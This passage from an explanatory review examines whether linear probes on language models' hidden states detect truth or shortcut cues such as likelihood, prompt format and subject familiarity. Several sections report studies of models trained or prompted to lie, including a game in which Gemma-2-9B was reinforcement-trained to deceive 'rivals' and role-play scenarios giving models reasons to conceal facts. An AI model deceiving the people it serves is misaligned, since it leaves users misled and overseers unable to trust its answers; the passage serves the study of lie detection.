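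In their most striking transfer result, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Number comparisons and vocabulary seem to share little on the surface. But truth and likelihood almost coincide on the affirmative Spanish statements, so this result does less to rule out likelihood as the cue than the results on negations do.

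The model's size also mattered. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by superficial features such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the largest model, they separated along a common direction. The same probing method may therefore find mostly shortcuts in a small model but something more general in a large one.

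Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They showed a model labelled Spanish translations, added a probe's direction to the hidden states of a false statement, and measured how far the model moved towards labelling it "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between the average true and average false hidden states in the cities and negated cities datasets scored 0.85. The same kind of direction from the likelihood dataset scored 0.70, even though it classified truth poorly elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood match closely on the Spanish words. A direction that changes a model's labels therefore doesn't necessarily represent truth.

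They acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from being commonly believed or verifiable, which was part of Levinstein and Herrmann's objection.

### Why an affirmative probe fails on negations

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failure with two directions in the space of hidden states. They used six topics, four of them taken from the True-False dataset, and added a negated version of each. They then approximated the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

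$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i + \tau\,\mathbf{t}_G + \tau p\,\mathbf{t}_P$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i$ is the average for that dataset, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative and $-1$ for negated. The general truth direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $\mathbf{t}_P$ does so in affirmative sentences but points from true to false in negated ones.

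In affirmative sentences, true and false statements differ along $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$, and nothing in the data separates the two parts. In negated sentences they differ along $\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P$. If a probe points along the affirmative direction, the separation it sees between true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(\mathbf{t}_G+\mathbf{t}_P)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_G-\mathbf{t}_P) = \|\mathbf{t}_G\|^2-\|\mathbf{t}_P\|^2$$

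If the two directions have equal length, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer, it ranks false negated statements above true ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes seem to have done. They used a different model and nonlinear probes, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict their scores.

In Llama 3 8B, $\mathbf{t}_G$ had an AUROC close to 1 on left-out topics for both affirmative and negated sentences. $\mathbf{t}_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative sentences but close to 0 on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark found the same reversal for likelihood, so $\mathbf{t}_P$ may partly reflect how closely the words in a statement are associated. A logistic probe trained on both kinds of sentence reached about 95% accuracy on left-out topics.

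Other cues remained even in these data. Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the hidden states and found that a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the probe didn't transfer to other topics. They concluded that there are topic-specific features correlated with truth and recommended balancing topics in the training data.

They also tested their method on replies that Llama 3 8B wrote in role-play scenarios, some of which gave it a reason to lie. The method correctly classified 94% of 104 clear lies and clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. This is encouraging because the model wrote the replies itself. But the scenarios supplied the relevant facts, such as a hidden termite problem in a house for sale, so the test doesn't cover mistakes the model makes from ignorance. It also excluded half of the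 208 replies because they were too ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable.

There is some independent reason to expect language models to have a truth feature. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. This is close to Azaria and Mitchell's original argument and makes it more credible that the feature exists, but it doesn't show whether a particular probe has found it.

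### Two targets that agree on every training case

Negated statements are useful for testing whether a probe has learned truth or likelihood, because the two differ in them. If two targets agree on every training case, more data of the same kind can't show which one a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this "perfect aliasing" and studies it in a game.

In each round, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes every round, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the bit. A probe reads the hidden state just before the answer and predicts the true bit.

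Suppose an experimenter trains the probe only on rounds with allies. The true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are then always the same, so training a "truth probe" and training a "prescribed-answer probe" are the same computation and produce the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. Hence, on rival rounds,

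$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

This follows from the labels alone. The labels for the prescribed answer are the truth labels reversed, so an AUROC of 0.1 for truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied in every evaluated rival round. At the final layer, probes trained on ally rounds had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival rounds. Probes trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true bit could still be read from them. The low score therefore did not mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

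Validation on ally rounds would not have revealed the failure on rival rounds. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a newly trained probe and a probe trained earlier on a reference version both classified held-out ally rounds perfectly. On the same rival rounds, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other had 0.986.

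The reversal did not occur in two models that always gave rivals the same answer, whatever the bit. Probes trained only on ally rounds had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for these models. The comparison between training methods is also confounded, because the mixed probes had both labelled rival rounds and about twice as many training examples. Because the prompt states the bit, a probe may just be detecting a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, so it was probably not detecting a copy in that version. These results don't show that the model uses the information, and adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's hidden states made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested.

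Truth probes trained on synthetic statements have a similar ambiguity, because a true statement in their training data is also usually what a well-behaved assistant is supposed to say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. They then tested it on data in which truth conflicted with one other cue at a time. They put wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers in the prompt to make false answers more likely than true ones. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.982, so training on negations seems to have kept it from relying on likelihood.

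One experiment set truth against compliance by telling the model to answer in square brackets, then supplying a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.070. A version of the probe trained on statements in a chat format scored only 0.105, so the unfamiliar format isn't the main explanation.

von Klinski and colleagues then added training questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and labelled the answers by their factual correctness. The new probe, which also used one more topic, scored 1.000 on both tests. They had designed the training data to remove these cues, so this is not very surprising, as they say themselves. A more demanding test placed true and false answers after instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther, which the training data didn't include. The new probe scored 0.976, against 0.885 for the chat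 version of the old one.

A probe can pass tests for known cues and still rely on unknown ones. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had nearly perfect scores on tests for three cues: likelihood, compliance, and agreement with the beliefs of a character the model was playing. But on the true and false answers placed after the character instructions, its AUROC was 0.171.

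## What changes when the model writes the text itself

Probes trained on statements generated from tables learn from text that the model read but did not write. In current language models, feeding the same prompt and text back through the model (forced decoding) reproduces the hidden states of generation, apart from small numerical differences. A model therefore has nearly the same hidden states whether it is writing a falsehood or reading it in the same context. Writing matters because it changes which texts occur, which prompts precede them and which errors they contain.

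### Reading and writing the same text

To write, a model converts the last layer's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. The model then processes that token the same way it would process one from a file, with no record of where it came from. If earlier hidden states contain something like a plan or a doubt, forced decoding reproduces it, because the model computes it from the same tokens. A concern like Hammond's, that experimenters study one task and draw conclusions about another, therefore applies less here than it would to a comparison of people reading and composing sentences.

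The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. With three significant digits, for example, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. During generation, a model usually handles one token at a time and reuses stored results from earlier tokens. Forced decoding can process a whole text at once, so it may add the same numbers in a different order.

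*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares generation with and without stored results in three models, using school mathematics problems. In a 16-bit number format, the two methods' outputs always diverged at some point, even when the model took the most probable token at every step. In a 32-bit format, the two methods produced the same tokens. Because each run continued from its own tokens, the experiment shows that rounding can change what a model writes, but it doesn't measure how much rounding affects a probe on a fixed text.

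*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. Khatri ran three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying the number format and how many texts were processed together, then checked how often a probe's verdict changed between runs. At the last token of the prompt, where both runs read identical text, 0.08% of verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% at the twentieth generated token. But the rate was 0.15% where the two runs' tokens matched at the positions Khatri checked, and 12.9% where the tokens had diverged.

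These probes classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri expects probes on harder tasks to be more sensitive. Still, rounding seems to affect probes mainly by changing the text. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by saving the generated tokens and running forced decoding on them instead of generating the answer again.

Which model wrote the text can also matter little. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe trained on another model's text came within 0.02 AUROC of one trained on text from the model it probes. However, detectors in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) generally did best on their own model's answers.

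### The same answer after a different prompt

Hidden states depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so an experimenter can change them by changing only the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues did this in the role-play test described earlier, using 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, they collected a truthful answer from the model acting as an ordinary assistant and a false one from the model playing a character.

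They first tested probes on each answer after the prompt that had produced it. In this version, the prompt alone reveals the label, since every false answer follows a character prompt and every truthful one follows the assistant prompt. They then placed the truthful answers after the character prompts too. The false answers stayed where they were, and all the wording was unchanged. The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these five probes:

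| Probe's training data | AUROC, each answer after its own prompt | AUROC, both answers after the character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Facts following instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive or to be truthful | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
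| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |

The probe in the first row lost the most even though the model wrote the answers in its training data, and the probe in the last row barely changed even though experimenters supplied its training statements. The training prompts differed between honest and dishonest examples for the first three probes but not for the last two. The probes also differ in other ways, including which token they read, but the pattern suggests that on-policy text can contain its own shortcut cues when the prompt varies with the label.

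The first test is closer to how the model produced the answers, but the second is better at separating truth from the prompt. Anyone who ran only the first would have thought the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly as good as the others.

Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so it had the right answers available when it wrote these false ones. A model that makes an ordinary factual error may have no right answer for a probe to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of context than about detecting when a model lacks the right answer.

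A prompt can also reveal the answer more directly. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six collections used to test hallucination detectors and found that in four of them, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. They call this arrangement "teacher-forced", a narrower use of the term than forced decoding in general. A score based only on the overlap in wording between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one collection, HaluEval. The exact figure deserves some caution because their formula gives one number per pair of answers, and it is unclear how that number ranks individual responses. On the two collections they classed as freely generated, the same score performed at chance.

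### How sampling selects falsehoods

Suppose that a model has to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and that it assigns these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Chicago (false) | 0.50 |
| Honolulu (true) | 0.35 |
| New York (false) | 0.14 |
| Oslo (false) | 0.01 |

For simplicity, this example treats each answer as a single token. An experimenter who makes a false statement by random substitution picks one of the three wrong cities with equal probability, whatever probabilities the model assigns them. Sampling picks each answer in proportion to the model's probability for it, so the model writes something false 65% of the time, and $0.50/0.65$, or 77%, of those falsehoods are "Chicago".

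The sampling settings also affect what the model writes. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a higher temperature makes unlikely answers more common. At very high temperatures, sampling becomes much like random substitution. At the other extreme, greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

| Source of the falsehood | Chicago | New York | Oslo | Average original probability |
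|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random substitution | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.22 |
| Sampling, $T=2$ | 59.9% | 31.7% | 8.5% | 0.34 |
| Sampling, $T=1$ | 76.9% | 21.5% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Chicago is the only false answer to which the model assigns a higher probability than the true one. Random substitution produces Chicago a third of the time, while greedy decoding always produces it. With a more realistic table of 200 wrong cities, random substitution picks Chicago only once in 200 times, and the average probability of the false answer falls to about 0.003.

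This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the $n$ false answers have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that add up to $q$, the average probability of a falsehood sampled at $T=1$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{q}\,p_i = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{q}{n}$$

where $q/n$ is the average under random substitution. The two are equal only if the model finds all the false answers equally probable.

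When CH-Wang and colleagues had the model generate errors, they let it choose only between its two most probable tokens at each step. In the example, that would leave Chicago and Honolulu, so every falsehood would be "Chicago". For some of their synthetic errors about restaurants, they replaced attributes in the source with values drawn at random from the whole dataset. A probe trained on these synthetic errors could rely on a mismatch that would be much weaker in the model-generated ones.

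Each token only has to be probable given the tokens before it, so a long answer may still be improbable as a whole, as in Azaria and Mitchell's Pluto example. Generation therefore selects for errors that were probable at the point where the model wrote them, even if the whole answer was not.

### How generation selects the facts

Sampling text from the model also changes which subjects the errors are about. Generating statements from a table typically produces true and false statements about the same subjects, whether or not the model has learned anything about them. When a model answers questions, its errors are concentrated on the subjects it has learned least about.

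Suppose that a model answers correctly 99% of the time about one person and 35% of the time about another, and that an experimenter asks about each of them 100 times. There will be about 134 correct answers, 99 of them about the first person, and 66 wrong ones, 65 of them about the second. A detector that ignores the answer and scores only the person as "well known" or "little known" then has an AUROC of

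$$\frac{99}{134}\cdot\frac{65}{66} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{99}{134}\cdot\frac{1}{66}+\frac{35}{134}\cdot\frac{65}{66}\right) \approx 0.86$$

The second term counts each tie as half. In a synthetic dataset with one true and one false statement about each person, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.5.

So changing the text can also increase a cue's validity. Familiarity with the subject, which is useless in the balanced synthetic dataset, becomes useful in the model's own answers. A probe trained on those answers could learn this cue and might be good at warning of likely errors. But its score would reflect whether the model knows about the person, so it would give true and false answers about a well-known person the same score.

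### Errors that come from recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hidden states have this limitation. It divides factual errors into two kinds. An associated hallucination comes from something the model learned about the subject, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often occurs with his name. An unassociated hallucination has no such basis, such as when a model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

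Cheang and colleagues took people from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for each person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The models completed 12,293 short prompts by greedy decoding. The researchers labelled an answer correct if the name or date extracted from it matched the database. If it didn't match, they had another language model judge the answer.

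To sort the wrong answers, they ran each prompt a second time while blocking attention to the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens, so later tokens could no longer draw on the name. They then compared the probabilities for the next token with the name available, $P$, and with it blocked, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

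KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if blocking the name does not change the distribution. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as the cut-off. They classed wrong answers above it as associated and the other wrong answers as unassociated. Llama 3 8B had 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

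They trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers for training and 200 of each for testing. The AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five random splits, were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Subject's last-token hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
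| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral 7B gave a similar result for the final token, with 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. Synthetic training data can't explain the low scores for associated errors, because the model wrote all the answers and the detectors were trained on the same kind of error they had to find.

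Popularity here means monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. This measure uses neither the answer nor the model's hidden states, yet it identified unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability did. The subject of the question evidently accounts for much of what makes these errors detectable.

Cheang and colleagues also describe a pattern in the hidden states that could explain the difference. In the later layers, when the model has little information about a person, the hidden states at the end of different prompts remain fairly similar. The researchers suggest that the template's wording dominates these states. When the model retrieves information about the person, the states spread out, whether or not the answer is right. A probe can identify the cluster of states with little retrieval, but the states for many associated errors are mixed in with those for correct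 answers.

This is why a detector of recall misses associated errors. Suppose a probe's score rises with how strongly the answer draws on stored information about the subject. "Chicago" would score high both as the city where Obama studied, which Cheang and colleagues count as correct, and as the city where he was born, which is wrong. Any threshold strict enough to reject the wrong answer would probably reject many correct ones too. The same probe could reject "Oslo" as his birthplace, so it might seem to detect truth on statements made by random substitution. This last point is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues did not train on such statements.

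An experiment without probes supports the same conclusion. Cheang and colleagues retrained Llama 3 8B to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering those it got right. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That is close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

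About 16% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were associated errors, but the share varied with the subject's popularity. For the least popular people, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up about 29% of the mistakes. A detector could therefore look better on a test set of obscure people than it would on questions about famous ones.

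A single overall score can hide this. Suppose that one probe had the two AUROCs for the final token, 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones. Its overall AUROC would be the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of error is:

$$\text{AUROC}=0.69a+0.93(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of errors that are associated. With 16% associated errors the result is 0.89, and with 29% it is 0.86. Either would look like a good detector, even though it would rank an associated error above a correct answer in nearly a third of comparisons.

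There are two reasons not to read too much into the division. Reliance on the subject's name varies by degree, and the average for correct answers is just a convenient cutoff. The procedure also sorts errors by a property of the model's internal processing, so errors that rely little on the name look different inside the model partly by construction. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention analysis, and point out that changing the hidden states themselves gave a similar pattern.

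Another difficulty is that the cut-off applies only to wrong answers. Every associated error relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while some correct answers rely on it only weakly. A probe might use that difference to separate some associated errors from correct answers, and then even 0.69 would overstate how much it had learned about truth.

Still, 0.69 is above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, while the answer's probability was no help. The hidden states may therefore contain some information about truth that the model's confidence doesn't reflect. The models were also small, and the prompts were short completions about four kinds of personal fact. Marks and Tegmark found a more general direction for truth in larger models, so the overlap between associated errors and correct answers might also shrink with size, though Cheang and colleagues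 did not test that.

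## Testing the probes on the model's own answers to questions

Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on a model's own answers, but only on short completions about four kinds of personal fact. Servedio and colleagues tested SAPLMA itself on two new kinds of data. The first keeps Azaria and Mitchell's tables and templates but replaces the absurd falsehoods with ones the model is more likely to generate. The second is the model's own answers to quiz questions.

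### False values that the model finds plausible

For each true statement, the procedure substitutes every other value of the property into the same template, and the model under test computes the perplexity (PP) of each resulting sentence. Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b therefore have separate datasets.

Let $C$ be the set of candidate sentences for one fact, including the true one. The procedure keeps the fact only if the true sentence is among the $\alpha|C|$ candidates with the lowest perplexity, where $\alpha = 0.1$. If there are 200 possible countries, the sentence with the correct country must be among the 20 with the lowest perplexity. Servedio and colleagues treat this as a filter for facts the model knows.

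A false candidate $c$ then stays in only if

$$PP(c) < (1+\beta)\,PP(\text{true}), \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

Perplexity is an average per token, so a 10% difference compounds over a sentence. If the true and false sentences each have ten tokens, the difference compounds to a factor of $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$, so the false sentence must be at least about 39% as probable as the true one. By contrast, the sentence about Vaduz was about 3,600 times more probable with Liechtenstein than with Belgium. The rule doesn't limit how much more probable a false sentence can be than the true one.

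Finally, the procedure rescales the perplexities to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into probabilities:

$$\text{NormPP}(c) = \frac{PP(c)-PP_{\min}}{PP_{\max}-PP_{\min}}, \qquad P(c_i) = \frac{e^{-\text{NormPP}(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\text{NormPP}(c_j)}}$$

Suppose three candidates have normalised perplexities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Their weights are 1, 0.607 and 0.368, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The procedure keeps at most the ten most probable candidates, narrows these to the smallest group that covers 90% of the probability, and draws one from that group. The top two cover only 81% here, so all three remain.

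This weighting is mild, since the most plausible candidate is never more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the least plausible. It may be even milder in practice, because the formula takes the minimum and maximum over all of $C$, including candidates that the 10% limit has removed. For example, if perplexities range from 20 to 120 and the true sentence has a perplexity of 24, the limit is 26.4. Every remaining candidate then has a normalised perplexity below 0.064 and a weight above 0.93. So the falsehoods are plausible mainly because of the limit.

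For tantalum, whose symbol is Ta, random substitution had produced "Cs", and the new procedure produced "Tm". For the crocodile, which lives in fresh water, the new procedure produced "grassland/savanna", so a falsehood that is plausible under Llama 2-7b can still look silly to a person.

The filters removed most of the data. Llama 2-7b's version has 1,570 sentences, compared with 5,472 for the same five topics in the True-False dataset. Servedio and colleagues left out the scientific facts, which didn't come from a table. Of the 1,570 sentences, only 118 are about elements and 116 about animals. The filter for known facts is very strict for properties with few possible values. With three possible states of matter, $\alpha|C|$ is 0.3, so no statement about an element's state could pass unless the program rounds up.

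### How much of the old score survives

Servedio and colleagues trained probes on the original statements and on the refined ones, then tested both on refined statements from a left-out topic. These are the accuracies for layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, next to the reproduced scores on the original test:

| Left-out topic | Original training, original test | Original training, refined test | Refined training, refined test |
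|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.930 |
| Inventions | 0.885 | 0.789 | 0.796 |
| Elements | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.662 |
| Animals | 0.788 | 0.584 | 0.632 |
| Companies | 0.867 | 0.777 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.832 | 0.745 | 0.769 |

The first average is 0.828 if it includes the scientific facts. When the falsehoods become plausible, the probe keeps about three quarters of its old margin over the chance level of 0.5, and slightly more if it also trains on plausible falsehoods. For OPT-6.7b at layer 20, its best layer, the average over the same topics falls from 0.719 to 0.648 with the original training data and to 0.640 with the refined data.

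Implausible falsehoods therefore explain only part of the original result. They seem to matter most for the animals topic, but that topic has only 116 sentences, so its score has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

The refined falsehoods often had lower perplexity than the true statements. A probe that classified likely sentences as true would therefore tend to score below 0.5 on these statements, but the probe trained on the original data scored 0.745. Servedio and colleagues reasonably take this as support for Azaria and Mitchell's hypothesis that hidden states carry information about truth beyond the model's probabilities.

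The net drop in accuracy may understate how much the absurd falsehoods had helped, because the new test also filtered for known facts, which should have raised accuracy. Limiting perplexity also doesn't remove every shortcut cue. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave some property values low perplexity whatever the subject was. A false sentence might therefore pass the limit because its value is common in general, while the true value is tied to the particular subject. A probe could separate the two by how closely the subject and value are associated, which isn't quite the same as truth.

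### Ten answers to each quiz question

For the second dataset, Servedio and colleagues used TriviaQA, a collection of questions and answers from 14 quiz websites. They put ten example questions in the prompt, each with a hand-written answer in a full sentence, such as "The Chicago Bears won Super Bowl XX". The model followed the pattern and answered in full sentences. The researchers sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and discarded repeated answers and those of fewer than five tokens.

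GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer from TriviaQA. If $v_{i,k}$ is 1 when answer $k$ to question $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the share of correct answers is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{i,k}, \qquad \text{and the question stays in if } |p_i - 0.5| < 0.1$$

Servedio and colleagues used this filter to find facts that the model partly knows but tends to hallucinate about. They reasoned that a model that always answers correctly knows the fact, and one that always answers wrongly knows little or nothing about it. The filter also balances true and false sentences about the same fact. In one example, Llama 2-7b produced four sentences naming Arthur as Guinevere's husband, two naming Lancelot and one naming a "Sir Leonne".

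The result was 4,978 answers from Llama 2-7b and 5,242 from OPT-6.7b. Servedio and colleagues trained SAPLMA on the answers from 13 quiz websites and tested it on those from the remaining one. The first two columns of scores below show the average accuracies. The last column is for probes trained on the True-False dataset and tested on OPT-6.7b's answers.

| Layer | Llama 2-7b, trained on its answers | OPT-6.7b, trained on its answers | OPT-6.7b, trained on True-False |
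|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.594 | 0.555 | 0.535 |
| 20 | 0.579 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| 24 | 0.568 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| 28 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.553 |
| 32 (last) | 0.562 | 0.567 | 0.538 |

With about 5,000 answers, an accuracy of 0.594 is too far above 0.5 to be chance, but it is too low to be useful for checking facts. Fitting the threshold didn't help. The average fell from 0.594 to 0.587 for Llama 2-7b at layer 16, and from 0.583 to 0.567 for OPT-6.7b at layer 20. (The paper prints a fitted average of 0.587 for OPT-6.7b at layer 16, but the 14 scores in that column average 0.541.) In Azaria and Mitchell's test on generated sentences, by contrast, a fitted threshold recovered much of the lost accuracy. Here the probe ranks the answers badly. If its scores were normally distributed with equal variance for true and false answers, an accuracy of 0.594 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63.

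### More than a failure to transfer

Servedio and colleagues write on their poster that probes trained on the True-False dataset don't generalise well to facts generated by a language model. That is true, but the experiment's main results are for probes trained on generated answers, which also failed. For OPT-6.7b, training on the model's own answers instead of synthetic statements raised the best average only from 0.577 to 0.583. For Llama 2-7b at layer 16, probes trained on synthetic statements did slightly better than those trained on generated answers on some websites (0.648 against 0.628 on one) and worse on others (0.571 against 0.635).

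Shortcut cues in the training data can't explain this on their own. In the earlier example with a truth feature and a plausibility feature, the synthetic probe fell to 56% on text where plausibility was uninformative, but a probe trained on that text would have reached 69%. If the quiz answers were like that, retraining should have helped. Either the hidden states contain little usable information about which of these answers are true, or the way the experimenters chose, labelled or processed the answers kept the probe from using it.

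Servedio and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other collections. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and they used its five most common topics. Each figure below is for the best layer, averaged over two random splits for TruthfulQA and over the five topics for SQuAD 2.0.

| Answers | Model | Number of answers | Trained on generated answers | Trained on True-False |
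|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2-7b | 842 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7b | 331 | 0.524 | 0.541 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 2-7b | 760 | 0.535 | 0.562 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT-6.7b | 421 | 0.513 | 0.592 |

Probes trained on synthetic data did slightly better in all four rows, though picking the best of five layers inflates such small differences. The TruthfulQA probe was trained on half of the answers and tested on the other half, yet it performed at about chance. This is also surprising because, unless the split kept all answers to a question together, the probe had been trained on labelled answers to the questions in its test.

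### What the half-right filter removes

The half-right filter removes nearly all the information a probe can get from the question alone, such as how familiar its subject is. If every question contributes as many correct answers as wrong ones, a score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of 0.5, as in a balanced synthetic dataset. The tolerance of 0.1 changes little, because even a score that perfectly separated questions with 60% correct answers from those with 40% could only reach 0.60.

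Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always answers 400 questions correctly, always gets 400 others wrong, and gets 200 right half the time. A detector gives each question a score of 2, 1 or 0 according to whether the model knows the answer, wavers or doesn't know it. With one answer per question, the detector's AUROC is

$$0.8 + 0.2\cdot 0.8 + \tfrac12\cdot 0.2\cdot 0.2 = 0.98$$

The first term covers correct answers to known questions, which outrank every wrong answer. The other terms cover correct answers to wavering questions, which outrank wrong answers to unknown questions and tie with wrong answers to other wavering questions. If the experimenter keeps only the 200 wavering questions, the same detector's score drops to 0.5.

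Real models do seem to have this kind of signal. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests probes on three newer models, Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, using questions about financial documents. A probe that reads the hidden state before the model starts answering reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 among the answers the model was confident about. At that point the hidden state is the same for every answer the model might sample, so the probe can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, and the half-right filter would remove almost all of its signal.

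Servedio and colleagues' scores are therefore a poor estimate of how well a probe would work as a warning system on an ordinary mix of questions. But removing the signal from the model's familiarity with the subject is a strength of their design when testing whether the model "knows" that a particular sentence is false, because being familiar with a subject isn't the same as knowing whether a sentence about it is true.

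A more troubling problem is that the filter may select some questions for which the model lacks the knowledge it was meant to guarantee. Servedio and colleagues chose questions the model answers correctly half the time because they wanted facts it has partly learned. But a model that chooses at random between two candidates, one of them correct, is also right half the time. In that case, the model has no information about which candidate is correct, so no probe could find any.

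The wrong answers that remain after filtering also tend to be ones to which the model assigns almost as much probability as the right one. Lancelot, for example, is closely associated with Guinevere. Using the prompt and Llama 3 8B, Cheang and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.69 for errors that came from learned associations, not far above the rough figure of 0.63 for the quiz answers.

Still, telling right answers from wrong ones within a question isn't hopeless. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a question $q$, relative to some scoring method $S$, as the share of pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$ that the method ranks correctly:

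$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

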